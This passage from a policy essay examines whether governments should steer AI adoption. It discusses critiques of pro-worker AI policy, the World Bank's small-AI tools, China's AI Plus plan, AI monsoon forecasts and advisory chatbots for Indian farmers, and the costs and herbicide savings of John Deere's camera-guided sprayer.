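Gans gives the example of education. People who could read and write once did very well because few others could, and mass schooling ended that advantage. Yet nobody thinks universal schooling is bad for workers. Under the five categories, it would count as expertise-levelling, so its effect on workers would be classed as only ambiguous. The teacher's aid might be expertise-levelling too, if it lets less skilled people teach well. Gans concludes that a technology's effects are too hard to predict for this kind of sorting.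 He would start with a specific market failure, as economists did when they saw that the price of fossil fuels left out the cost of pollution. He thinks none of the nine policies is obviously connected to such a failure.

Much of Gans's criticism can be fairly answered. A skill can become more valuable even as more people acquire it, if demand grows faster than the number of people who have it. Data science barely existed as an occupation in 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also do not claim that expertise-levelling is bad, and they note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always mean the same thing. Gans overstates his point about the policies too, since the tax proposal addresses a bias against hiring and competition law addresses the influence of dominant developers.

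But the reply about schooling implies that a technology can fail the pro-worker test and still be very good for most workers, which makes the test a poor guide to what governments should pay for. Acemoglu and colleagues seem to accept this in practice, because looser licensing would encourage the kind of competition between workers that they call ambiguous. Gans is also right about prediction, and Acemoglu and colleagues are tentative about several of their own examples, including a search tool that American patent examiners already use. A government that wanted pro-worker AI would have to check what happened to wages and tasks after people started using a tool, because it could not tell from the design whether the tool was pro-worker.

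### Small AI

Acemoglu and colleagues worry that experts' skills will lose value. In many poor countries, a shortage of experts is the more pressing problem. An app that identifies a crop disease may not take work from an agricultural adviser if no adviser ever visits the village. The overall risk of replacement is also lower in poorer countries. When it launched its annual development report, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones.

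In April 2026 the Bank had published a brief on these cheap, task-specific tools, *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). It claimed, without giving sources, that farmers could already diagnose pests from smartphone photographs and that "lightweight" AI tutors had produced gains comparable to an extra year of school. The Bank presented its evidence in August in the *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which also made clear how broadly it defines small AI.

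| Application | Use | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf | Small model on the phone, offline |
| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Small model on the phone, offline |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' questions in Swahili | Small language model on its own server |
| Rori | Teaches mathematics by text message | Large model in the cloud |
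| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call | Large model in the cloud |

Of the five tools, only Nuru and Cough Against TB use narrow models. PROMPTS uses a language model that its developers adapted from Meta's Llama, and Rori, the tutor behind the report's figure of about a year's learning, uses a large model that runs in a data centre. Ask Viamo Anything isn't even a narrow application, since people can ask it about health, farming, education and much else. All five work on phones that people already own.

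For farming, the Bank recommends adapting AI to local crops, soils and seasons, and delivering advice by voice to people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone. It cites a comparison in which Nuru diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. A more accurate diagnosis benefits a farmer only if there is an affordable treatment that saves enough of the crop to cover its cost. The Bank also cites a weather forecasting programme in the Indian state of Telangana, where farmers changed how much they spent on their crops.

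For schools, the Bank considers AI tutoring ready for wider use, mainly because of randomised trials such as Rori's in Ghana. It also recommends tools that help teachers plan lessons and mark work. In a field experiment in Brazil, software marked pupils' essays and gave feedback. Teachers spent more time discussing structure and argument with their pupils, who did better on an important university entrance examination. This use of AI is much closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues want than a tutor that teaches alone. The evidence from Sierra Leone is weaker, because teachers there preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to a web search, but this doesn't show that pupils learned more.

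The Bank is more cautious elsewhere. It does not yet consider language models a priority for frontline health care, and it says it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI speeds up economic growth or improves services at scale. An AI business adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only firms that were already doing well. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Basic conditions limit schools even more. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text, so a tutor that works by text message would be of little use to most of them.

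The Bank says narrow models are easier to trust because a model with one task is simpler to evaluate, an advantage that Aguirre would recognise. They can also do better than larger models at that task. A small model with extra training on Nigerian posts detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a much bigger one. So far, governments have mostly bought older, narrower kinds of AI. In the procurement records the Bank examined, 78.5% of systems used predictive or optimising models and 7.6% used generative AI. These figures count contracts and don't measure how well the systems worked.

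Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, has said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. This is true if he means that they needn't build them, but Rori depends on somebody else's large model, and developers usually make small language models by adapting larger ones. Small models are becoming more capable. The smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Even so, the Bank's case shows only that most countries can do without building advanced general models, because other countries build them. The Bank doesn't ask anyone to stop building them, and it advises countries to adopt existing tools, then adapt them, and in a few cases eventually develop advanced models of their own.

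The Bank's argument for public support is simpler than the one for pro-worker AI. A useful tool for poor farmers may never earn back its cost, because they cannot pay what it is worth to them. Adapting a model to an African language with few digitised texts may be unprofitable for the same reason. The Bank wants governments to open up their data, provide computing power and favour tools that work offline. It also advises them to use their buying power to test tools and expand the successful ones, for example in agricultural advice, health care and education.

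### China's AI Plus programme

China's government is pursuing adoption on a far larger scale. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) set out a plan to speed up the use of AI in virtually every industry and part of society by 2035. *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (China Daily, 2025) listed six areas: science and technology, industrial development, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. These areas are so broad that they hardly give priority to any sector. The government sets priorities in later documents for individual sectors, including an *“AI + Education” Action Plan* that aims for a new form of "smart education".

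China's headline targets are for adoption of new AI applications, such as intelligent devices and agents, to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards. Neither deadline has arrived, and meeting both targets would not show that China's farms or factories produce more. The State Council also wants wider use of agents, whereas Aguirre would allow autonomy only within strict limits. An adoption target for agents gives officials a reason to spread them before anyone has shown that they are safe.

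China is pursuing AI Plus alongside work on general models. The State Council's plan also calls for research into various approaches to AI and for more data, computing power and trained people. The manufacturing plan, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, alongside specialised models for every industrial sector. It also calls for the selection of 1,000 enterprises to serve as examples. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes AI Plus as a continuation of China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

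The World Bank reports that the biggest benefits from AI in China went to firms that were already highly productive, in regions with good digital infrastructure, strong financial systems and competitive markets. This research does not evaluate the programme, but if the pattern holds, moving from early adopters to 90% of users would bring in many firms that gain less. The Bank also reports that generative AI reduced job advertisements in China, especially for highly educated people at the start of their careers.

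### Should governments choose sectors at all?

Governments that run schools have to decide which software to use, and refusing to buy AI is also a decision. Public money can fund tools for users who are too poor to attract companies, and trials whose results every school or farm adviser can use. Companies have little reason to fund trials that might show their products don't work. Better evidence is badly needed. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

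That lack of evidence is also a reason for caution, because officials may commit to a tool before anyone knows whether it works. The Bank warns that governments have less technical capacity than companies, and that citizens usually cannot opt out of a public system. Adopting a technology can also be a mistake even when it works. Automated cutting and sewing machines have existed for decades, but clothing factories in Bangladesh and Cambodia seldom use them because workers there cost less. Subsidizing the machines would displace workers without making clothes cheaper to produce.

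Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that public funding can also protect weak products from competition. They suggest prizes for the best results instead of contracts that specify a product in advance. They note that China makes the firms in its favoured industries compete fiercely and that most of the firms it subsidises will fail, but they doubt that American politics would tolerate so many public failures. A government that will not let projects fail may keep paying for a poor AI tutor or crop adviser long after a better one is available.

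Choosing a sector does not determine what kind of AI gets built, since education can include both software that helps teachers and software intended to replace them. The case for steering AI towards a sector is strong for schools, where the state is already the main buyer, and for advice to small farmers, who cannot pay much for it. It is weaker for factories and large farms, because their owners can measure what a machine saves and buy it themselves. If these owners automate too much because taxes favour software over staff, changing the taxes is a more direct remedy than picking an industry to support.

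None of these policies would slow the development of general agents. They might speed it up a little, because a government that pays for thousands of AI tutors and repair assistants would also be paying the companies whose general models those tools run on.

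## Weather forecasts and phone advice for small farmers

Companies have even less reason to make weather forecasts for small farmers than other kinds of advice, because a farmer can easily pass a forecast on to a neighbour who hasn't paid for it. In 2025 India's government sent monsoon forecasts to the phones of about 38 million farmers. Those forecasts relied on narrow models. The best-known chatbot for farmers runs on a general language model, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

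### How a model learns to forecast the weather

A conventional forecast comes from a supercomputer that divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics for each cell. A machine-learned weather model is instead trained on past weather, usually a "reanalysis", which is a global reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six machine-learned models on the Indian monsoon. Many of them were trained on data from 1979 to about 2018.

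During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, which means the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at a great many points. It predicts the state a few hours later. The training program then compares this prediction with what happened and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error. In simplified form, with a step of six hours:

predicted x(t + 6h) = f(x(t))

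error = average of (predicted x − actual x)²

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and f is the model. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones, which is one reason forecasts are less accurate for later days.

India's forecasts used two models. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learned entirely from data. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale movement of air and uses neural networks for physical processes that the equations do not capture well.

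Once trained, these models need far less computing power than conventional ones, so a weather office without a supercomputer can run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting points. If the monsoon arrives in a particular week in 12 of 30 runs, the raw probability for that week is 40%. Raw probabilities need correcting, because Masiwal and colleagues found that the models were generally overconfident, and the event happened less often than the percentages implied. The models had all been trained to predict global weather over the next few hours, not the start of the monsoon.

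### Why the start of the monsoon matters

Only about 55% of India's farmland has irrigation, according to Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level* (2026). Farmers on the rest have to wait for rain. A farmer who sows after the first showers may lose the seedlings if two dry weeks follow, but waiting too long shortens the growing season, and the farmer may have already bought seed for a crop that needs a long one.

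A useful definition of onset therefore has to exclude false starts. In the definition India used in 2025, onset is the first five-day wet spell that is heavy enough by local standards and is not followed, within 30 days, by a ten-day period with less than 5 millimetres of rain in total. Forecasters also counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south, because farmers told them they did not consider April or May rain part of the monsoon.

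In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025), the economists Burlig, Jina and colleagues used Indian harvests between 1997 and 2022 to estimate how a late monsoon affects crop yields. A monsoon that arrived three weeks late cut rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%, even when total rainfall was the same. An early monsoon is therefore good news, especially for farmers considering cotton.

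India has long had an official forecast of when the monsoon will reach Kerala. But the arrival date in Kerala is almost uncorrelated with the date elsewhere, so the forecast is of little use to a farmer 1,000 kilometres further north.

### The village trial in Telangana

The best evidence that a local forecast helps farmers comes from Telangana, in south-central India. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages, excluding those with a lot of irrigation, to three groups. They offered 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 villages neither. The forecast group had 497 households and the comparison group 495, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised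 trials.

In May 2022 interviewers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they expected the monsoon. Farmers in the forecast villages then learned that it would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause, and continue after 29 June. This was an average year, and the forecast was right. It was bad news for farmers who had expected an earlier monsoon and good news for those who had expected a later one.

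| Change compared with similar farmers who had no forecast | Bad news | As expected | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land under cultivation | −22% | No clear change | +21% |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | About −10% (imprecise) | No clear change | +31% |
| Farm profit, all farmers | −$400 | No clear change | −$65 |
| Farm profit, farmers unaffected by floods | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |

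Farmers acted on the forecast. Those who received good news were also 33% more likely to plant cash crops such as cotton. Farmers who received bad news were 43% more likely to run a business off the farm, and those who received good news were 36% less likely, though neither of these two figures is statistically significant on its own.

The effect on income is much less clear. Heavy floods hit the area in early July, and good-news farmers lost more because they had planted more valuable crops. Their farm profit fell by an estimated $65 on average, with a standard error of $345, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about $740 to a gain of about $610. The result for farmers who escaped the floods seems closer to what one would expect, but it is also imprecise and relies on a smaller group that the researchers singled out after the floods.

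Burlig and colleagues also combined spending, assets, savings and livestock into a welfare index. The index rose by 0.06 standard deviations across all farmers offered the forecast, and their food consumption per person rose by 7%. The insurance had no measurable effect on the index. Both gains are small enough, relative to their uncertainty, that a second trial might not find them.

Welfare rose most among the bad-news farmers, by 0.14 standard deviations, although their farm profits had fallen by around 40%. Lower spending on inputs cannot explain this, because profit is calculated after subtracting that spending, and the estimated extra $80 from other businesses is far too little. These farmers may have borrowed less at high interest or felt more secure, but the trial does not establish the cause.

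### The forecast in the trial was statistical

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the Telangana forecast with a statistical method, published in 2016, that looks for regional "tipping points" in climate data from the months before the monsoon. The method is narrow, but it does not use a machine-learned weather model, such as a neural network trained on decades of global weather.

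The trial is therefore evidence that accurate local forecasts are useful, however they are produced. It supports India's later AI programme only if the AI forecasts are about as useful, and they differ in timing and delivery. The Potsdam forecast arrived roughly 40 days before the onset, early enough for farmers to change crops or rent more land. The AI forecasts cover at most four weeks and are much better at one week than at four. In the trial, people working with a well-known crop research institute visited farmers at home to give them the forecast and show them the forecast's past record, whereas the 2025 programme mostly sent text messages.

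Machine learning clearly widens forecast coverage. In 2024 the Potsdam Institute had onset forecasts for three parts of India. A global weather model predicts rainfall for every part of the country at once, and researchers can test it on each part before anyone sends out a message.

### The 2025 programme

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, not including Telangana. The programme followed a 2024 pilot with 9.45 million farmers in five states, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by Precision Development, a non-profit that worked on the messages.

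The University of Chicago team behind the forecasts had decided that sending a forecast was only worthwhile if it beat what a farmer already knew. This is a harder standard than it sounds. Meteorologists usually compare a forecast with the historical average, but a farmer also knows whether the rains have started yet. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built that knowledge into a simple statistical model:

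P(onset next week, given no onset yet) = P(onset next week) ÷ P(no onset yet)

In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by then, the chance rises to 42%, which implies that the monsoon has not started by that date in about 21% of years (0.09 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.21). If an AI model gave a farmer still waiting for the monsoon a 30% chance, it would look much better than the 9% historical average but would be less accurate than the 42% estimate, which needs only past records and the fact that the monsoon has not started.

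By this standard, the AI models alone were not good enough beyond one week. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined AIFS, NeuralGCM and the statistical model, giving each more weight at the lead times where it had been most reliable. The statistical model used 124 years of rain-gauge records, which helped considerably to make the AI usable.

They scored the combined forecast with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the monsoon arrives that week and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast improved on the farmer's own knowledge by about 15% one week ahead. The improvement was smaller at longer range but lasted for four weeks. It was also smaller in a separate test on 1965 to 1978, when there were no weather satellites to supply good starting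 conditions. The earlier period is a useful check because the AI models had been trained on much of the later one, which could have made them look better than they were.

The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. In forecasts that started on 20 May, both AI models had predicted the pause. That year the combined forecast scored about 20% better than the historical average and also beat the statistical model of what farmers knew.

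The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* says that the two chosen models "best predicted the monsoon". Masiwal and colleagues are more cautious in the research paper, writing that there were too few seasons to rank the models definitively, that no model did best on every measure, and that practical considerations also influenced the choice.

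Timing was a bigger problem than accuracy. The forecasts covered 28 map squares, each roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven, the monsoon had already begun, by the farming definition, before the first message went out. In five others, farmers received one message one to three days after the onset. Aitken and colleagues reasonably left these late messages out of their accuracy scores because they don't test the model, but the messages were useless or confusing to the farmers who received them.

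### Whether farmers gained from it

Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* says that the programme "helped farmers proactively adjust their planting decisions", but the number of messages sent cannot establish that. In phone surveys in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh, 31% to 52% of farmers told the agriculture ministry that they had adjusted their plans, mostly by changing when they prepared the land or sowed. These results are encouraging, but the surveys had no comparison group, and many farmers adjust their plans whenever the rains are late.

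Precision Development ran a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 blocks (a block is a subdivision of a district) received recorded phone calls as well as text messages, while those in 61 other blocks received only the texts. The researchers asked about 1,000 farmers in each group what they remembered, planted and harvested. Since both groups got the forecast, the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

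Aitken and colleagues argue that forecasts should be judged by whether farmers change their decisions, not by harvests. A cautious farmer might respond to a warning by planting a drought-resistant variety that yields less, and be glad of the protection even if the drought never comes. This is a fair point about any single season, and it may partly explain the results for farmers in Telangana who received bad news. But farmers will also change their plans because of a convincing forecast that is wrong. The argument holds only if the probabilities are accurate and farmers understand them, so measuring changed decisions cannot replace testing accuracy. Over many seasons and districts, a forecast that never improved anyone's income or security would be hard to defend.

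### The 2026 forecasts

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched its own AI-based forecasts of monsoon onset. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reported that they covered 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one territory, and were updated every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. The blocks are much smaller than the 200-kilometre squares used the year before. The minister for earth sciences gave the error as four days, but he did so at the launch, before the forecasts' performance in 2026 could be measured.

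Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*, reported that the IMD expected rainfall at 90% of the long-term average and a 60% chance of a deficient season. The IMD had also predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days, but it came about five days after the end of that range, as Deccan Chronicle complained in its editorial *Monsoon* (2026). The missed date was for the traditional Kerala forecast, so it is not evidence against the new block forecasts. But farmers may not draw that distinction, because the same office issues both.

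By July, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) had described a shrinking sowing period and listed weak local advisories among the threats to small farmers. Evidently, a forecast for every block does not guarantee that farmers get useful advice.

### Advice by phone before chatbots

Farmers who get a forecast still have to work out what to do. Agricultural advisers are supposed to help, but in Telangana fewer than one farmer in ten got weather information from the government or its advisers, and most asked other farmers. Phone services have tried for years to supply the missing advice through text messages and recorded calls.

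In their 2019 review, *Realizing the potential of digital development*, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach pooled trials from sub-Saharan Africa and India and found that digital advice raised yields by about 4% and the odds of using recommended inputs, such as fertiliser, by 22%. If 20 farmers in 100 would have used an input without the advice, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 22% increase raises the odds to 0.305, which means about 23 farmers in 100 would use the input, three more than without the advice.

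A 4% gain in yield is modest, but a text message costs very little, and a farmer who harvests two tonnes would gain 80 kilograms. People wrote those messages, and software only delivered them. An AI adviser therefore has to raise yields by more than 4%, or match that gain for less money, before anyone can credit the improvement to AI.

### Photo diagnosis and Farmer.Chat

Phone advice can improve on a standard message by examining the farmer's own plants, as the leaf-diagnosis app Nuru does. When Latifa Mrisho and colleagues tested Nuru on cassava in East Africa in 2020, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Checking six leaves on each plant raised its accuracy to between 74% and 88%. The study did not measure harvests. Cassava's viral diseases have no cure in the field, but a farmer with a correct diagnosis knows to pull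 up the sick plant and not to take cuttings from it.

Farmer.Chat accepts a much wider range of questions. Digital Green, a non-profit that began by making videos with Indian farmers, built it on a large language model. When someone asks a question by text or voice, the software searches a library of agricultural material for relevant passages, and the language model turns them into an answer in the user's language. The library is meant to keep the model from inventing advice, but it only reduces the risk, because the search may find the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one.

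In a 2024 paper on the system, Namita Singh and colleagues reported that it had served more than 15,000 farmers in four countries and answered over 300,000 questions. That shows demand, but people also use services that give poor answers, and the paper did not compare the harvests of farmers who had the chatbot with those of similar farmers who did not. A useful trial would give some villages the chatbot and others ordinary text messages, because those are the cheaper alternative.

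### The claims for Saagu Baagu

The reported gains from Telangana's Saagu Baagu project are much larger. The state government ran it with the World Economic Forum and Digital Green, starting with about 7,000 chilli farmers. The partners reported that yields rose by 21% and prices by 8%, while farmers used 9% less pesticide and 5% less fertiliser. They also reported that income per acre roughly doubled, rising by about $800 in one crop cycle. The state then announced an expansion to 500,000 farmers.

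The figures are at least consistent with one another. A 21% larger harvest sold at an 8% higher price brings in 1.21 × 1.08 = 1.31 times as much money. If costs had been about two thirds of a farmer's revenue and then fell slightly, a 31% rise in revenue would double the farmer's net income.

But these are the programme's own claims, based on a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial. The claimed yield gain is five times the pooled figure from earlier trials, so it needs stronger evidence. Chilli prices and the weather change a great deal from year to year, and farmers who join a new project may be keener or better off than their neighbours. The project also combined several services, including chatbot advice, soil tests, AI-based crop grading and a sales platform. Even if the whole gain were real, better access to buyers might account for more of it than the advice did.

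### Who notices when the advice is wrong

A poor farmer who plants on a false forecast of onset may lose the seed and have no money to buy more. The Potsdam forecast was right 73% of the time when tested on the years from 1965 to 2015. If that rate holds and each year is independent, the chance of four correct years in a row is 0.73⁴, or about 28%, so most farmers who rely on the forecast will see it fail within four years. They are more likely to forgive the failure if they were given a probability rather than a promise, which is a practical reason to send percentages even though they are harder to explain.

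A mistaken message also reaches everyone at once, so millions of farmers may act on it and all need new seed in the same week. When a single farmer misjudges the weather, the neighbours may still do better.

Still, forecasting is among the safest useful applications of AI in terms of human control, partly because its errors are unusually easy to catch. The weather office's gauges show whether the rain came, and the next weekly message can correct the last one. The Chicago team stored its 2025 forecasts publicly when it made them, so outsiders can check the scores. The ministry can replace a poor model or stop the messages, and farmers still decide when to sow.

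Bad crop advice is harder to detect than a bad weather forecast. A farmer who sprays the wrong product and loses part of the harvest may blame the insects or the rain, and nobody else will hear about it. Each chatbot user gets a different answer, so outsiders can't score the advice as they would a public forecast. Digital Green can correct its library and review samples of conversations. A local adviser who sees both the field and the answer can catch mistakes that neither the farmer nor the company would notice, but that check is missing in villages that no adviser visits, where the chatbot would be most valuable.

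## Camera-guided weed spraying on large farms

Companies already sell narrow AI to large farms in North America without public support. One of the best-known products is See & Spray, a weed sprayer from the American machinery maker John Deere. A conventional sprayer covers the whole field with herbicide. See & Spray uses cameras to find the weeds and opens only the nozzles that can reach them. When it launched in 2021, it worked only on bare ground. Deere later added maize, soybeans and cotton, and the version for 2027 also handles wheat, barley, canola, sugar beet and beans, as AgriNews reported in *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026).

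### How the sprayer finds a weed

On bare soil, anything green is a weed. In a growing crop, the software has to tell one green plant from another while the sprayer moves at up to 15 miles (24 kilometres) an hour. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, describe how it does this:

1. Cameras along the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, photograph the ground.
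2. For each pixel, a trained classifier estimates the probability that it shows a weed, the crop or neither.
3. If the probability of a weed exceeds a threshold, the software treats that spot as a weed.
4. The software works out where the weed is and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach it.

The farmer sets the threshold by choosing one of five sensitivity levels. In 2022 the threshold was 0.4 at the highest sensitivity, 0.7 at medium and 0.9 at the lowest. A low threshold wastes herbicide on plants and soil that resemble weeds, while a high one lets weeds survive.

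Avent and colleagues measured how often weeds were missed by staking nearly 8,000 of them in five states, adding blue dye to the herbicide and checking which plants turned blue. Pigweeds have developed resistance to many herbicides, and small ones were among the hardest weeds to hit. For pigweeds 2.5 centimetres tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, the estimated chance of a hit was 91% at the highest sensitivity, 73% at medium and 53% at the lowest. The classifier probably missed more than these figures suggest, since some plants were sprayed only because they stood next to a weed that the cameras had detected. One pigweed species can grow up to 29 centimetres in a week, so a plant that survives the first spraying may be too big to kill at the next.

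### How much herbicide it saves

Deere's own figures are averages across its customers. In *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024), the company claimed a 59% herbicide saving on more than a million acres. The next year, John Deere (2025) reported a saving of nearly 50% on more than five million acres (two million hectares), in a season with more weeds and frequent rain.

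Field trials show that herbicide savings can differ widely from the average. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) reports savings of 44% to 91% in a demonstration on five soybean fields. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024) reports smaller savings in Arkansas and Mississippi. Koenig Equipment's *Soybean Targeted Spray Technology Study* (2025) reports that the sprayer treated 90% to 91% of the ground in a trial by the seed company Beck's, in fields with moderate to heavy weeds.

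| Where and when | Herbicide saved |
|---|---|
| Deere customers, 2024 (company figure) | 59% |
| Deere customers, 2025 (company figure) | Nearly 50% |
| Iowa, five fields, 2024 | 44% to 91%, average 76% |
| Arkansas and Mississippi, 2021–22, two sprayings in the growing crop | 28% and 37% |
| Arkansas, 2022–24, two sprayings at the highest sensitivity | 42% and 51% |
| Beck's weedy fields, 2025 | 9% to 10% |

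The university trials are not fully independent. Some of the researchers who wrote the Arkansas and Mississippi study worked for Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed the sprayer. Blue River also helped to fund the later Arkansas trial.

Savings depend on weed density because each weed triggers several nozzles, which wet an area far bigger than the plant. At one spraying in the Arkansas and Mississippi study, weeds covered less than 2% of the ground, yet the machine sprayed about 64% of it. A simple model shows why. If weeds grow at random,

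share of field sprayed = 1 − e^(−d × a)

where d is the number of weeds per square metre and a is the area the machine sprays for each one. Suppose a is half a square metre (an assumed figure). With one weed every five square metres, the machine sprays about 10% of the field. With two weeds per square metre it sprays 63%, and with five it sprays 92%. Real weeds often grow in patches, so the sprayed areas overlap more and the savings are larger than the formula implies.

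The advertised percentages also leave out part of the herbicide bill. Farmers usually spray a "residual" herbicide over the whole field at planting to stop seeds from sprouting, and weed scientists advise them to spray more of it during the season. In the later Arkansas trial, a full year's herbicides cost about $106 per acre. Halving the herbicide sprayed after the crop came up would save 35% of that. But weed scientists at the University of Arkansas recommend that farmers still apply the residual products to the whole field at that stage, which would cut the saving to about 20%. Farmers who follow this advice need a machine with two tanks and two booms, or a second trip across the field. The Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a rival sprayer, and recommends two-tank machines as they come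 onto the market.

Chemicals averaged 7.7% of production costs on American row-crop farms between 2017 and 2022. Cutting chemical spending by 20% to 35% would lower a farm's total costs by roughly 1.5% to 2.7%, before the cost of the machine.

### Missed weeds and harvests

Surviving weeds can drop seeds that sprout for years, so one season's results may be misleading. In *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) repeated the same treatment on each of their Arkansas soybean plots for three years. They sprayed some plots completely and used the camera system on the others, at either its highest or lowest sensitivity.

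| | Whole plot sprayed | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigweeds left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Increase in pigweed seedlings from soil samples, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

At the highest sensitivity, the camera system controlled weeds about as well as spraying the whole field. The lowest sensitivity would have saved a farmer more money at first, but at that setting the number of weeds present at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 11,300 in the third.

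The yields are harder to explain, because the weediest plots produced the most soybeans. Avent and colleagues suggest that herbicide slows the crop a little, so plants that escape it can put more energy into growth. But the two sensitivity levels differed in sprayed area only at the first of the two sprayings, and the earlier study in Arkansas and Mississippi found no yield gain. Trials that Deere commissioned in seven states found an average gain of 2 bushels of soybeans per acre (about 130 kilograms per hectare). At an assumed price of $10 a bushel, that gain would be worth $20 an acre, often more than the savings on herbicide, so Deere's case for the machine depends heavily on the yield gain, which is its least settled result.

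### When the sprayer pays for itself

In 2025 Deere charged $5 for each acre of growing crop that the machine left unsprayed. The farmer also has to buy the equipment. The saving per acre and the number of acres needed to recover the purchase price are

net saving per acre = s × (H − F)

break-even acres = U ÷ [s × (H − F)]

where s is the share of the field left unsprayed, H is the herbicide cost of spraying a whole acre, F is the fee and U is the price of the upgrade. The Arkansas budget put U at $40,000 for a sprayer that already had the right positioning equipment and nozzles, and $80,000 for a basic one.

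| Case | s | H | Net saving per acre | Break-even at $40,000 | Break-even at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere's 2025 average | 50% | $21 (assumed) | $8.00 | 5,000 acres | 10,000 acres |
| Iowa average | 76% | $21 | $12.16 | 3,290 acres | 6,580 acres |
| Very weedy fields | 10% (assumed) | $21 (assumed) | $1.60 | 25,000 acres | 50,000 acres |
| First spraying in the later Arkansas trial | 42% | $43 | $15.96 | 2,510 acres | 5,010 acres |

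The $21 figure comes from Iowa, where farmers saved $15.70 per acre by leaving 76% of the ground unsprayed. The table assumes no interest, no extra repairs, no change in yield and no loss of speed. An acre sprayed twice counts as two acres.

In the first row, a farmer who sprays 1,000 acres a year would recover $40,000 in five years. The average American farm had 463 acres in the 2022 agricultural census and would need almost 11 years to recover that amount at one spraying a year. The early buyers had much larger farms. According to PNW Ag Network, over 1,000 machines covered the five million acres in 2025, or somewhat under 5,000 acres each. At the average saving, many of these buyers could recover $40,000 in little more than a year.

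Avent and colleagues calculated that, at the highest sensitivity, a $40,000 upgrade would pay for itself after 266 to 1,229 hectares (about 660 to 3,040 acres). Their threshold is lower partly because they counted two sprayings with expensive herbicides. Their range for the $80,000 upgrade is almost the same, which is hard to explain when it costs twice as much.

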